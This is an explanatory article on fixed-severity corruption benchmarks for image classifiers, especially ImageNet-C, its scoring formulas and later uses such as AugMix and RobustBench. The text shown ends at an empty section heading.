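# Fixed-severity corruption benchmarks for image classifiers and the weaknesses they miss

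## What corruption robustness is and how it was tested before 2018

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". Its corruption robustness is its average accuracy on pictures with ordinary kinds of damage, such as sensor noise from poor light, blur from a moving camera, fog, or heavy compression. This matters wherever machines use images that no person has screened, as in driving or surveillance. Since 2019, most researchers have measured corruption robustness with ImageNet-C, which applies fifteen kinds of damage at five preset strengths each. Before that, there was no common test, and researchers chose their own corruptions and strengths for each study.

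### Classifiers, training images and test images

The classifiers in this literature, including AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet, are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. To train a network, researchers run labelled images through it and adjust the numbers until its output, a probability for each class, comes close to the labels. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the most probable class is wrong, and top-1 accuracy is the share for which it is right. Some papers instead report top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the true class is among the five most probable. Dodge and Karam explain in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) that this looser measure exists because some photographs contain several objects but carry only one label.

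Researchers in this field mostly use two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The standard version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test on a separate set of 50,000 "validation" images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, all in colour and 32 pixels square. Researchers keep the test images out of training so that a network cannot score well by memorising them.

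ImageNet's standard test images are the same kind of photograph as its training images. Both come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that people upload their better shots. Few blurred photographs therefore appear in either set. Images unlike the ones a classifier trained on are called "out-of-distribution", and a noisy or blurred photograph is a simple example.

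Accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to accuracy on corrupted ones. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested 1,174 ready-made models on ImageNet with and without added noise. Two models had nearly the same accuracy on clean images, 78.4% and 78.8%, but with noise one fell to 30.5% and the other to 59.2%.

### Corruptions and the accuracy curve

A corruption is a function that takes an image *x* and returns a changed image *c*(*x*) with the same correct label. The function does not depend on which classifier is being tested. Most corruptions have a number in their code, called the corruption parameter, that sets their strength.

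Gaussian noise is the easiest case. A digital colour image stores three values for every pixel (red, green and blue), usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to each value, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and sets any result outside the scale to the nearest limit. The parameter σ controls the strength of the noise. At σ = 0 the image does not change. At σ = 10 about two thirds of the random numbers lie between −10 and 10, which looks like light grain. At σ = 100 the same share lie between −100 and 100, and the noise hides fine detail.

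Testing the same classifier at many values of σ gives a curve of accuracy against corruption strength. Dodge and Karam measured this curve for four networks, raising σ from 10 to 100 in steps of ten. At σ = 90, average accuracy was below 20%, although the authors judged that a person could still easily recognise the images.

Accuracy can drop at low noise levels. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) added uniform noise to images, changing each pixel by a random amount between −*w* and *w* on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. As *w* rose from 0 to 0.1, VGG-16's accuracy fell from 89.9% to 44.0% and AlexNet's from 70.0% to 19.3%, while human observers' fell only from 80.5% to 75.1%. Plots of accuracy against severity are typically s-shaped, with accuracy holding under slight changes, falling steeply over a middle range, and flattening out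 near the level of guessing.

A test at a few preset strengths samples this curve at a few points. Geirhos and colleagues instead summarized the curve by estimating the strength at which accuracy reaches 50%. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, used the area under the curve, scaled so that 1.00 means perfect accuracy at every strength. Each summary loses some information, and all but the 50% point depend on the maximum strength the experimenter chose to test.

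### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define the corruption robustness of a classifier *f* as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

The inner part is the probability that *f* gives the right label *y* after corruption *c* is applied to an image *x* drawn from the distribution *D* of ordinary images. The outer part averages that probability over a set of corruptions *C*, in principle weighting each by how often it occurs in the world. Nobody has good figures for how often fog of a given thickness appears in front of a camera, so in practice a test usually gives equal weight to each corruption its designers included, and the score depends on their selection.

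Adversarial robustness is a worst case. An adversarial example is an image with a small change that someone has computed specifically to fool one classifier, often too slight for a person to notice. Hendrycks and Dietterich write this kind of robustness as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

where δ is the added change and *b* a small limit on its size. Read literally, the formula looks for one change that does the most harm across all images. Attackers normally compute a fresh change for each image, and a definition in Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, fits that better. They start from the error set, all the possible images that the classifier gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly corrupted image falls outside this set. Adversarial robustness is the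 probability that a clean image lies further than some small distance from its nearest point.

Since both depend on the same set, they are related. For a linear classifier, whose boundary between right and wrong is flat, Ford and colleagues give the relation exactly. If a share μ of noisy copies of an image come out wrong at noise level σ, the nearest error lies at distance

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

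where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Take σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. The nearest error is then 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy lies σ√3072, or about 5.5, away. Random noise has to travel some 24 times as far as a tailored change to produce an error even once in a hundred tries. Real networks are not linear, but most of those in the experiments came close to this relation.

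A classifier can do well on average and still fail against an attacker. The link between average performance and performance against an attacker holds for Gaussian noise, but Ford and colleagues found it more complicated for other corruptions.

### Each study with its own corruptions

Early researchers mostly used "distortion" or "degradation" for what later ones call "corruption". They agreed that networks fail on damaged images but had little agreement on how to test this.

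In 2016, Dodge and Karam tested networks on five corruptions: Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, low contrast, JPEG compression, and JPEG2000 compression. Noise and blur did the most harm, while JPEG did little until its quality setting fell below 10 out of 100. They tested JPEG only at settings from 2 to 20 because trial runs had shown little loss above that. This range is sensible for finding where networks break, but averaging over it would make JPEG compression look far more harmful than averaging over the whole scale.

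Vasiljevic and colleagues studied only blur, using disc kernels to imitate an out-of-focus lens, straight lines for a moving subject, and wandering paths for camera shake. VGG-16's top-5 accuracy fell from 90.9% on sharp images to 61.0% on images blurred with a disc of radius 8 and given to the network at 256 pixels on the shorter side. When the same blurred images were enlarged to 512 pixels, accuracy was 22.5%. The blur radius was the same in both cases, so specifying the kernel and radius is not enough to determine how hard the test is.

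As a remedy, they tried fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) on a mix of sharp and blurred images. With discs of radius 2 to 8 in the mix, accuracy at radius 8 rose to 87.0%. Accuracy on camera shake also rose, from 69.0% to 80.8%, but accuracy on horizontal motion blur fell from 83.3% to 80.7%.

*On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhou, Song and Cheung, 2017) used much milder distortions. Its Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of at most 4 on the 0–255 scale. Applying noise, motion blur and defocus blur together to each ImageNet picture raised AlexNet's top-1 error from 42.9% to 53.1%.

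Dodge and Karam changed their test set-up from paper to paper. In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, they used noise levels from 0 to 100 and fine-tuned VGG-16 on one corruption at a time. On 50 ImageNet classes, training on noise raised the area under the noise curve from 0.52 to 0.77 but the area under the blur curve only from 0.28 to 0.30. Training on blur raised the blur figure and left the noise figure almost unchanged. Two months later, *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) compared people and networks at sorting photographs of ten dog breeds. Its noise levels ran from 40 to 200, because people in preliminary tests still did well at 100. In October 2017, they published *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, which used noise levels from 0 to 200 and classes chosen to be easy.

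| Study | Gaussian noise (σ, 0–255 scale) | Blur | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Karam, 2016 | 10–100 | Gaussian, σ 1–9 | 10,000 from ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
| Vasiljevic and colleagues, 2016 | none | disc radius 2–8, linear motion, camera shake, Gaussian σ 4 and 8 | ImageNet validation set |
| Zhou and colleagues, January 2017 | 0–4 | disc radius 0–4, random motion 0–4 | handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, ImageNet |
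| Dodge and Karam, March 2017 | 0–100 | Gaussian, σ 0–10 | three smaller datasets and 50 ImageNet classes |
| Dodge and Karam, May 2017 | 40–200 | Gaussian, σ 2–10 | ten dog breeds |
| Dodge and Karam, October 2017 | 0–200 | Gaussian, σ 0–10 | eight easy classes |

### Geirhos and colleagues: twelve corruptions, people and networks

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) conducted the most thorough of the early studies, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, which extends the 2017 preprint. They grouped ImageNet's fine-grained labels into 16 everyday classes, such as bear, bottle, car and knife, so that a person could choose among them with one click. For a network, they added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet labels in each everyday class and took the class with the largest total as its answer.

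They tried to compare people and networks fairly. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a patch of noise to limit further processing in the brain, and then had 1.5 seconds to respond. The networks (VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152) likewise made a single pass through each image. Most experiments had five or six observers, and twelve observers in total completed 82,880 trials in a controlled laboratory.

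Most of the corruptions had several levels. Uniform noise had eight widths from 0 to 0.9, and contrast had eight levels from 100% down to 1%. Blurring, high-pass filtering (which removes coarse structure and keeps fine detail) and three versions of a warping effect called an eidolon also had eight levels each. Phase noise, which scrambles how an image's spatial frequencies line up, had seven, and rotation had four. The remaining three corruptions had only two conditions each, such as colour and greyscale.

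People and networks did about equally well on the colour changes. People were more robust to everything else, by a small margin for low contrast and phase noise and a larger one for uniform noise, blur, rotation and the eidolons. People also spread their wrong answers over all 16 classes, whereas ResNet-152 labelled almost every image with strong uniform noise "bottle".

The next experiment used ResNet-50 networks with 16 outputs, trained from scratch on corrupted images. A network trained on one corruption beat the human observers on that corruption by a wide margin. In the dog-breed study, by contrast, Dodge and Karam found that networks stayed well below people even after fine-tuning on the same noise or blur. Both results can be right, because the experiments differed in two ways. Dodge and Karam's networks learned from 250 photographs, while the later ones learned from roughly a fifth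 of ImageNet's training set. Dodge and Karam also let their human subjects study each image for as long as they liked, with reference pictures beside it.

The networks generalized poorly to corruptions they had not been trained on. Training on one corruption slightly improved accuracy on a few others and reduced it on some. The most striking failure was between uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other. Training on more kinds of image did not solve the problem. Networks trained on eight kinds, including one of these two noises, were only 11 to 14% accurate on the other noise. Guessing gives 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

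Geirhos and colleagues conclude that training on corrupted images may not be enough, since no one can train on every possible corruption. Their results with the two types of noise are strong evidence that robustness to one corruption can completely fail to transfer to another that looks similar. The results are weaker evidence that transfer always fails, because Vasiljevic and colleagues had found considerable transfer between defocus and camera shake. How much a gain transfers seems to depend on the pair of corruptions, so the choice of test corruptions can determine whether a method looks like a general advance or a narrow fix.

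### Results that nobody could compare

Studies also chose very different corruption strengths. The noisiest images in Zhou and colleagues' study have one tenth of the noise, measured by σ, of the mildest noisy images in the dog-breed study. Both papers report how networks perform under "Gaussian noise", but one result is little help in predicting the other. Converting units would not make Geirhos and colleagues' results comparable either, because they turned their images grey and cut the contrast to 30% before adding any noise.

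The choice of corruption strength can also change which classifier scores higher. Vasiljevic and colleagues tested VGG-16 on images at one size, and on the same images at two sizes with the predictions averaged. At a blur radius of 2, the two-size version scored higher, 89.0% to 88.1%. It was slightly behind at radius 4 and well behind at radius 8, 51.4% to 61.0%. A researcher could have made either version look better by choosing which radius to report, even if the reported results were accurate.

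There is no sign that any of these authors did so, and several published whole curves, but no shared rule prevented it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) proposed a fixed test that summer in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*. One of their stated reasons was to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking".

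## ImageNet-C fixes fifteen corruptions at five levels (2018–2019)

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions at five strengths to each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. This gives 75 test conditions and, according to *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019), 3.75 million images. They put the corrupted images online, so anyone with a trained classifier can run the test and count its errors.

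### The fifteen corruptions

The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital. The machine-learning software package YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the original benchmark code, which shows how each corruption works.

Three of the corruptions are types of noise. Gaussian noise imitates the noise from a sensor in poor light. Shot noise imitates the grain that appears because light arrives in separate photons. The code treats each pixel value as an expected number of photons, draws a random count around that number, and turns the count back into brightness. A mid-grey pixel receives an average of 30 photons at level 1 and 1.5 at level 5, and fewer photons make the image grainier. Impulse noise, which bit errors can cause, sets randomly chosen colour values to their minimum or maximum.

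The blur group contains four corruptions. Defocus blur spreads each point over a disc. Glass blur imitates frosted glass by swapping pixels with random neighbours. Motion blur smears the image in a random direction. Zoom blur averages the image with slightly enlarged copies, as if the camera had moved quickly towards the subject.

Snow, frost, fog and brightness make up the weather group. Snow adds slanting white streaks, frost mixes in an image of ice crystals, and fog lays a computer-generated cloud over the scene. Brightness is in this group because daylight varies.

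The digital group consists of contrast, elastic transformation (which stretches and squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression. The code only lowers contrast and raises brightness, so the benchmark does not test the dimmer light or higher contrast that also occur in real photographs.

Real corruptions also vary at a given strength, and ImageNet-C includes this variation where possible. For example, each image gets its own fog cloud and its own direction of motion blur.

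### The five levels

For most corruptions, each severity level corresponds to an entry in a short list of numbers. For Gaussian noise, these are standard deviations (σ) of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 20, 31, 46, 66 and 97 on the 0–255 scale. The mildest level in ImageNet-C thus has five times the noise of the noisiest images in Zhou and colleagues' study, and the harshest is close to the top of the range that Dodge and Karam tested in 2016.

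For contrast, the setting is the fraction of the original contrast that remains, which is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 at levels 1 to 5. The code multiplies each pixel's distance from the image's average colour by this setting. A pixel 100 steps brighter than the average ends up 40 steps brighter at level 1 and 5 steps brighter at level 5.

The code has separate, milder lists for small images:

| Corruption | What the number sets | Standard images, levels 1–5 | Images of 32 × 32 pixels, levels 1–5 |
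|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation, 0–1 scale | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 |
| Shot noise | photons at full brightness | 60, 25, 12, 5, 3 | 500, 250, 100, 75, 50 |
| Impulse noise | share of values replaced | 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17, 0.27 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 |
| Brightness | amount added, 0–1 scale | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 |
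| Contrast | share of contrast kept | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 |
| Pixelation | share of width kept | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 | 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |
| JPEG compression | quality setting, out of 100 | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 | 80, 65, 58, 50, 40 |

Other corruptions use several numbers per level, which do not always rise together. Fog has the same thickness at levels 3 and 4 and differs only in texture. Elastic transformation becomes a different kind of distortion at level 3. The code first skews the whole image by moving three reference points, by up to 10% of its width at level 1 and 20% at level 2. At levels 3 to 5 the limit drops to 2%, and a much finer local warping causes most of the distortion.

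Hendrycks and Dietterich use several severity levels because corruptions occur at varying intensities. They do not explain how they chose the values, which are in the code but not in the paper. The values follow no apparent common rule. Gaussian noise grows by roughly half at each step, brightness rises in equal steps, and JPEG quality follows neither pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich may have picked the values by eye, by watching a classifier's errors, or in some other way.

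Some later papers nevertheless use the same values. *Spiking Neural Networks for Frame-based and Event-based Single Object Localization* (2022) uses them for Gaussian noise and JPEG compression. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), which concerns models that answer questions about pictures, uses them for Gaussian noise and contrast. Many users never need to look at the values. The Python package *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, available on PyPI, takes an image, the name of a corruption and a whole number for the severity.

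### Stored images and the rule on training

Researchers normally download the corrupted images rather than make their own. Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer this in the notes to their code, because the corruptions involve random numbers and each new set would differ slightly. The stored files also fix the image size, which matters for blur because Vasiljevic and colleagues had found that the same blur radius could do very different amounts of harm at two image sizes.

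Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG compression. They mention this but do not measure its effect on the scores.

ImageNet-C is meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it has not seen before. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that people do this well and have no trouble with a new Instagram filter. If a network had trained on the 15 test corruptions, its score would overstate its robustness to others. In the July 2018 version, they therefore said that networks should not train on any of the 75 conditions. In the 2019 version, they only discouraged training on the test corruptions and said that researchers should state clearly whether they had done so. They allowed training on other distortions, such as uniform noise. Uniform noise closely resembles Gaussian noise, which is one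 of the test corruptions, so a researcher can follow the rule and still prepare a network for part of the test.

ImageNet-C also includes four extra corruptions, one per group, for developers to tune their methods on. These don't count towards the main score. Speckle noise is stronger where the image is brighter, Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, spatter simulates rain or mud on the lens, and saturation makes colours stronger or weaker.

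### From 75 error rates to one score

The first step is to record the classifier's top-1 error under each of the 75 conditions. Write $E^{f}_{s,c}$ for the error of classifier *f* on corruption *c* at level *s*. The corruption error, or CE, adds up the five levels and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, the 2012 network that serves as the baseline:

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

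The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^{f}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}$$

Papers give both as percentages. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, lower is better, and a classifier worse than AlexNet scores above 100%.

A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any image, clean or corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a second score for the damage that corruption does. Relative CE uses the rise in error above the error on clean images:

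$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{f}_{s,c}-E^{f}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}$$

Relative mCE is the average of these 15 values. The paper prints the formula without the brackets, so it is unclear whether to subtract the clean error at every level or only once from the whole sum. The published results show that it is subtracted at every level. For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, this gives the paper's figure of 104%, while subtracting once would give about 83%.

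Here is an invented example for a single corruption. Classifiers A and B both have a clean error of 24%, and AlexNet's is 43.5%.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, error (%) | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 395 |
| Classifier A, error (%) | 30 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 265 |
| Classifier B, error (%) | 25 | 28 | 42 | 80 | 90 | 265 |

Classifier A's CE is 265 ÷ 395, or 67%. The relative CE first subtracts five times each model's clean error from its sum. This leaves 265 − 5 × 24 = 145 for A and 395 − 5 × 43.5 = 177.5 for AlexNet, so A's relative CE is 145 ÷ 177.5, or 82%. Under this corruption, A makes about two thirds as many errors as AlexNet, but its accuracy falls about four fifths as much.

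Classifier B has the same two scores, but its error barely rises at levels 1 and 2, then jumps from 42% at level 3 to 80% at level 4. B is the better choice for mild corruption and A for heavy corruption. Neither CE nor relative CE can guide that choice, because both add up the levels and don't show where a classifier's error rises sharply.

Even the five separate errors don't show exactly where B fails. For Gaussian noise, for example, levels 3 and 4 correspond to σ of about 46 and 66 on the 0–255 scale, so B could fail abruptly at 48 or at 64 and produce the same five errors.

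Dividing by AlexNet's errors is meant to make easy and hard corruptions comparable. Averaged over the five levels, AlexNet gets 92.3% of images wrong under impulse noise and 56.5% under brightness. The choice of baseline determines how much each corruption counts, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write in their 2019 paper that "any baseline will do". Suppose one classifier's error rate is 10 percentage points lower than another's under brightness and 12 points higher under impulse noise, and the two are equal on everything else. The first makes more errors in total but has the better mCE, because its CE is 17.7 points lower on brightness and only 13.0 points higher on impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich also mention the possibility of a baseline with 100% error everywhere, which would make the score a plain average of error rates and give the second classifier the better score.

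The relative score is even more sensitive to AlexNet's results. Brightness raises AlexNet's error by only 13 points and impulse noise by almost 49, so a point of added error under brightness counts nearly four times as much. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by about 17 points and that of SqueezeNet, a small network with similar clean accuracy, by about 39, which gives SqueezeNet a relative CE of 229% for that corruption. By design, the relative score measures only the error that corruption adds, so a classifier that got 80% of images wrong with or without corruption would score a perfect zero.

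### The first results

The authors tested networks trained only on clean images. A selection of their results, all in per cent:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
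| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 looks much more robust than AlexNet by mCE but slightly less robust by relative mCE. Error rates calculated from the published scores show why. AlexNet's average error on ImageNet-C is about 79%, some 35 points above its error on clean images. ResNet-50's is about 61%, which is 37 points above its clean error. ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors on corrupted images because its clean error is far lower and corruption raises both models' error by about the same amount.

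Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed" from AlexNet to ResNet. This follows from their results if relative mCE is the right measure of robustness in itself. They also said that the classifiers people had begun to call "superhuman" were decidedly subhuman. They did not test human observers on ImageNet-C, so this claim depends on other researchers' experiments.

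The later designs, DenseNet, which passes more information between layers, and ResNeXt, which processes it along many parallel paths, did better and also beat AlexNet on the relative score. The larger model of each pair also beat the smaller one. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but has a lower mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that corruption robustness might be a better measure of future progress than clean error, and they expected deeper and wider models to improve further.

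Hendrycks and Dietterich tried several ways to reduce ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7%. Adjusting the contrast of each image region before classification lowered it to 74.5%. Training instead on pictures repainted in artistic styles, a method that Geirhos and others had developed, lowered it to 69.3%.

Two failed methods bear more directly on the design of the test. One was to clean up noisy images with a denoising program, which raised the mCE to 82.1%. The paper attributes this to the program also smoothing away detail in images that had no noise, so that losses on the other corruptions cancelled any gain on noise. The other was stability training, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for an image and a noisy copy of it. It made the mCE worse at every setting tried. A study that tested only noise could easily have reported the denoiser as a success, which is good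 evidence for testing many corruptions together.

### ImageNet-P

The 2019 paper also introduced ImageNet-P, which tests whether a classifier's prediction stays the same as an image changes slightly. Each validation image has ten sequences of more than 30 frames, one for each type of change, such as a gradual tilt, a slow slide to the left or a little noise. The main measure is the flip probability, how often the predicted class differs from one frame to the next. Noise frames do not build on one another, so each is compared with the clean image instead. As with mCE, the overall score is the classifier's figure divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the ten changes.

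On ImageNet-P, ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the object slowly changed size. ResNet-50's average flip rate was 58.0% of AlexNet's. The flip rate is calculated without true labels, so a classifier that gives the same wrong answer on every frame gets a perfect score. VGG networks did worse than ResNets on ImageNet-C but could match or beat them on ImageNet-P, which suggests that stability and accuracy under corruption are partly separate.

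### The case for a fixed set

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to prevent shifting standards and cherry-picking, and they had a precedent in speech recognition. Researchers in that field already shared several collections of noisy recordings, and they paid more attention to street noise and background chatter than to sounds designed to fool a machine.

Fixed files remove much of a researcher's freedom to choose test conditions. Someone comparing Vasiljevic and colleagues' two versions of VGG-16 on ImageNet-C could not pick the blur radius that suits one of them. Both would be tested at the same five radii, and the researcher would have to report the other 14 corruptions too. Laboratories can also compare their mCEs directly without coordinating. This standardization is the strongest argument for preset levels, and it would hold even if the levels were badly chosen, as long as everyone used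 the same ones.

Hendrycks and Dietterich claimed that ImageNet-C does more than make results comparable. They expected a better score to indicate a general gain in robustness, because the corruptions are "diverse and numerous". They also wrote that the benchmark "comprehensively assesses each corruption type" because its levels run from "negligible to pulverizing". Their support for this claim is a picture of a frog under five levels of impulse noise. The 2018 version used a fish under five levels of pixelation.

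ImageNet-C's wide range of severity is an advantage over the early studies, some of which tested only mild noise and some only heavy noise. But the paper does not measure how hard each level is for people, or how much of an image's content it destroys. Its tables also give only totals over the five levels, so they don't show how any network's accuracy falls from one level to the next. Among recent papers that use the benchmark, *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because the object is often hidden, and *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) warns that the same level does not mean equal difficulty for different corruptions.

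### CIFAR-10-C and the warning about small images

Running 3.75 million images through a network takes time, but in July 2018 Hendrycks and Dietterich advised against using small images instead. They had found that results on corrupted 32 × 32 images were "not predictive of corruption robustness on larger images", though they gave no figures for this.

Six months later, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) released such a test in *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*. It contains the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at each of the five severity levels, with a separate file for each corruption. The 2019 paper lists CIFAR-10-C among several smaller editions and no longer contains the sentence about prediction.

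CIFAR-10-C is quicker to run than ImageNet-C because it has a fifth as many images for each condition, and each image has about a fiftieth as many pixels. But the two benchmarks use different severities. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, at σ = 0.10, falls between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C, and its strongest JPEG compression, at quality 40, is milder than level 1.

In an early version of the online notes to their code, Hendrycks and Dietterich offered CIFAR-10-C for "even quicker experimentation" but still warned that improvements on it "may be much less indicative of ImageNet-C improvements". A later version includes the offer without the warning.

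## How the benchmark became the standard (2019–2026)

ImageNet-C was easy to adopt because it reuses ImageNet's photographs and labels. By the end of 2019 researchers were designing training methods around its score, and by 2025 developers were reporting it for vision models with billions of parameters. Many of them changed the test to suit their own purposes, so two papers that report results "on ImageNet-C" may have measured quite different things.

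### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) introduced AugMix, an early training method that they evaluated using mean corruption error (mCE). AugMix is a form of data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images so that a network trains on more varied examples.

The program makes three altered copies of each training photograph, applying one to three random operations to each copy, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colour shades. It then blends the copies in random proportions and blends the result with the original. A long chain of operations can wreck a picture, but blending keeps much of the original visible.

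The network then sees the original and two separately blended versions, and training penalizes it for treating them differently. The quantity to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\mathrm{orig}},y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\mathrm{orig}};p_{1};p_{2})$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty for getting the label *y* wrong. In the second term, the three *p*'s are the network's class probabilities for the three versions. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far these probabilities lie from their average and is zero when they agree. The number λ is the weight on this divergence.

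Hendrycks and colleagues took care not to train on the test. They left out operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness, and they used no noise or blur. Their main results, in per cent:

| Test | Standard training | AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean error (ResNet-50) | 23.9 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet-C, mCE (ResNet-50) | 80.6 | 68.4 |
| ImageNet-P, flip rate relative to AlexNet (ResNet-50) | 57.2 | 37.4 |
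| CIFAR-10-C, average error of four networks | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C, average error of four networks | 55.6 | 38.3 |

With AugMix, ResNet-50's corruption error fell on all 15 corruptions, by between 7 points (brightness) and 21 points (contrast). Five rival methods tested in the same way had mCEs between 72.7% and 76.1%. Adding images repainted in artistic styles to AugMix lowered the mCE further, to 64.9%, but raised the clean error to 25.2%.

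Removing parts of the method showed that most of the gain came from variety in the training images. For one network on CIFAR-10-C, random operations alone cut the error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding blending lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty for disagreement lowered it to 11.2%.

A shared benchmark let readers compare AugMix with rival methods corruption by corruption, and repeat the test if they doubted the figures. But the paper already used two kinds of score. It divided errors on ImageNet-C by AlexNet's, as the benchmark requires, and reported plain error rates on the two CIFAR tests.

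### RobustBench and the move to other tasks

In October 2020, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking, mainly of defences against adversarial examples, because many published defences had turned out to be much weaker than their authors believed. It added leaderboards for common corruptions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These were secondary at first, and a later version of the paper lists 15, 4 and 7 entries on them, respectively, against 63 on the main adversarial leaderboard for CIFAR-10.

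The corruption score on RobustBench is plain accuracy, averaged over all corruption types and severity levels. Unlike mCE, it is not normalized by AlexNet's errors, so a model can rank differently on the leaderboard than in a table of mCEs.

RobustBench's maintainers run the standard evaluation themselves instead of copying figures from papers, a check that a downloadable dataset can't provide. They ask for the trained network and a public description of the method, and they publish results by corruption and severity level as well as the average. Readers can load many of the networks with two lines of code.

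Croce and colleagues' entry rules exclude any classifier that runs an optimization procedure while classifying, because such classifiers are hard to attack in a standard way. This also excludes some forms of test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to the unlabelled images it meets after training. They mention a separate evaluation for these methods as a possible extension. They also warn that a good result does not guarantee safety in real use, since the corruptions may not represent everything a model will face. In May 2022 they added a second set of corruptions, 3D Common Corruptions, to the ImageNet leaderboard, partly because these are more realistic.

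Other researchers applied the corruptions to new tasks. Michaelis and colleagues (2019) built a version for object detection, where a program must find and name each object in a scene. Their paper, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection: Autonomous Driving when Winter is Coming*, had self-driving cars as its intended application. They also released a package that applies the corruptions to any set of images, so researchers in other fields no longer had to write their own code.

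Researchers have also applied the corruptions to segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. After an elastic transformation, the classification label "dog" is still correct, but the dog's outline has moved. The outline stored for segmentation, or the box stored for object detection, is then slightly wrong unless someone moves it too.

### Scores from 2019 to 2025

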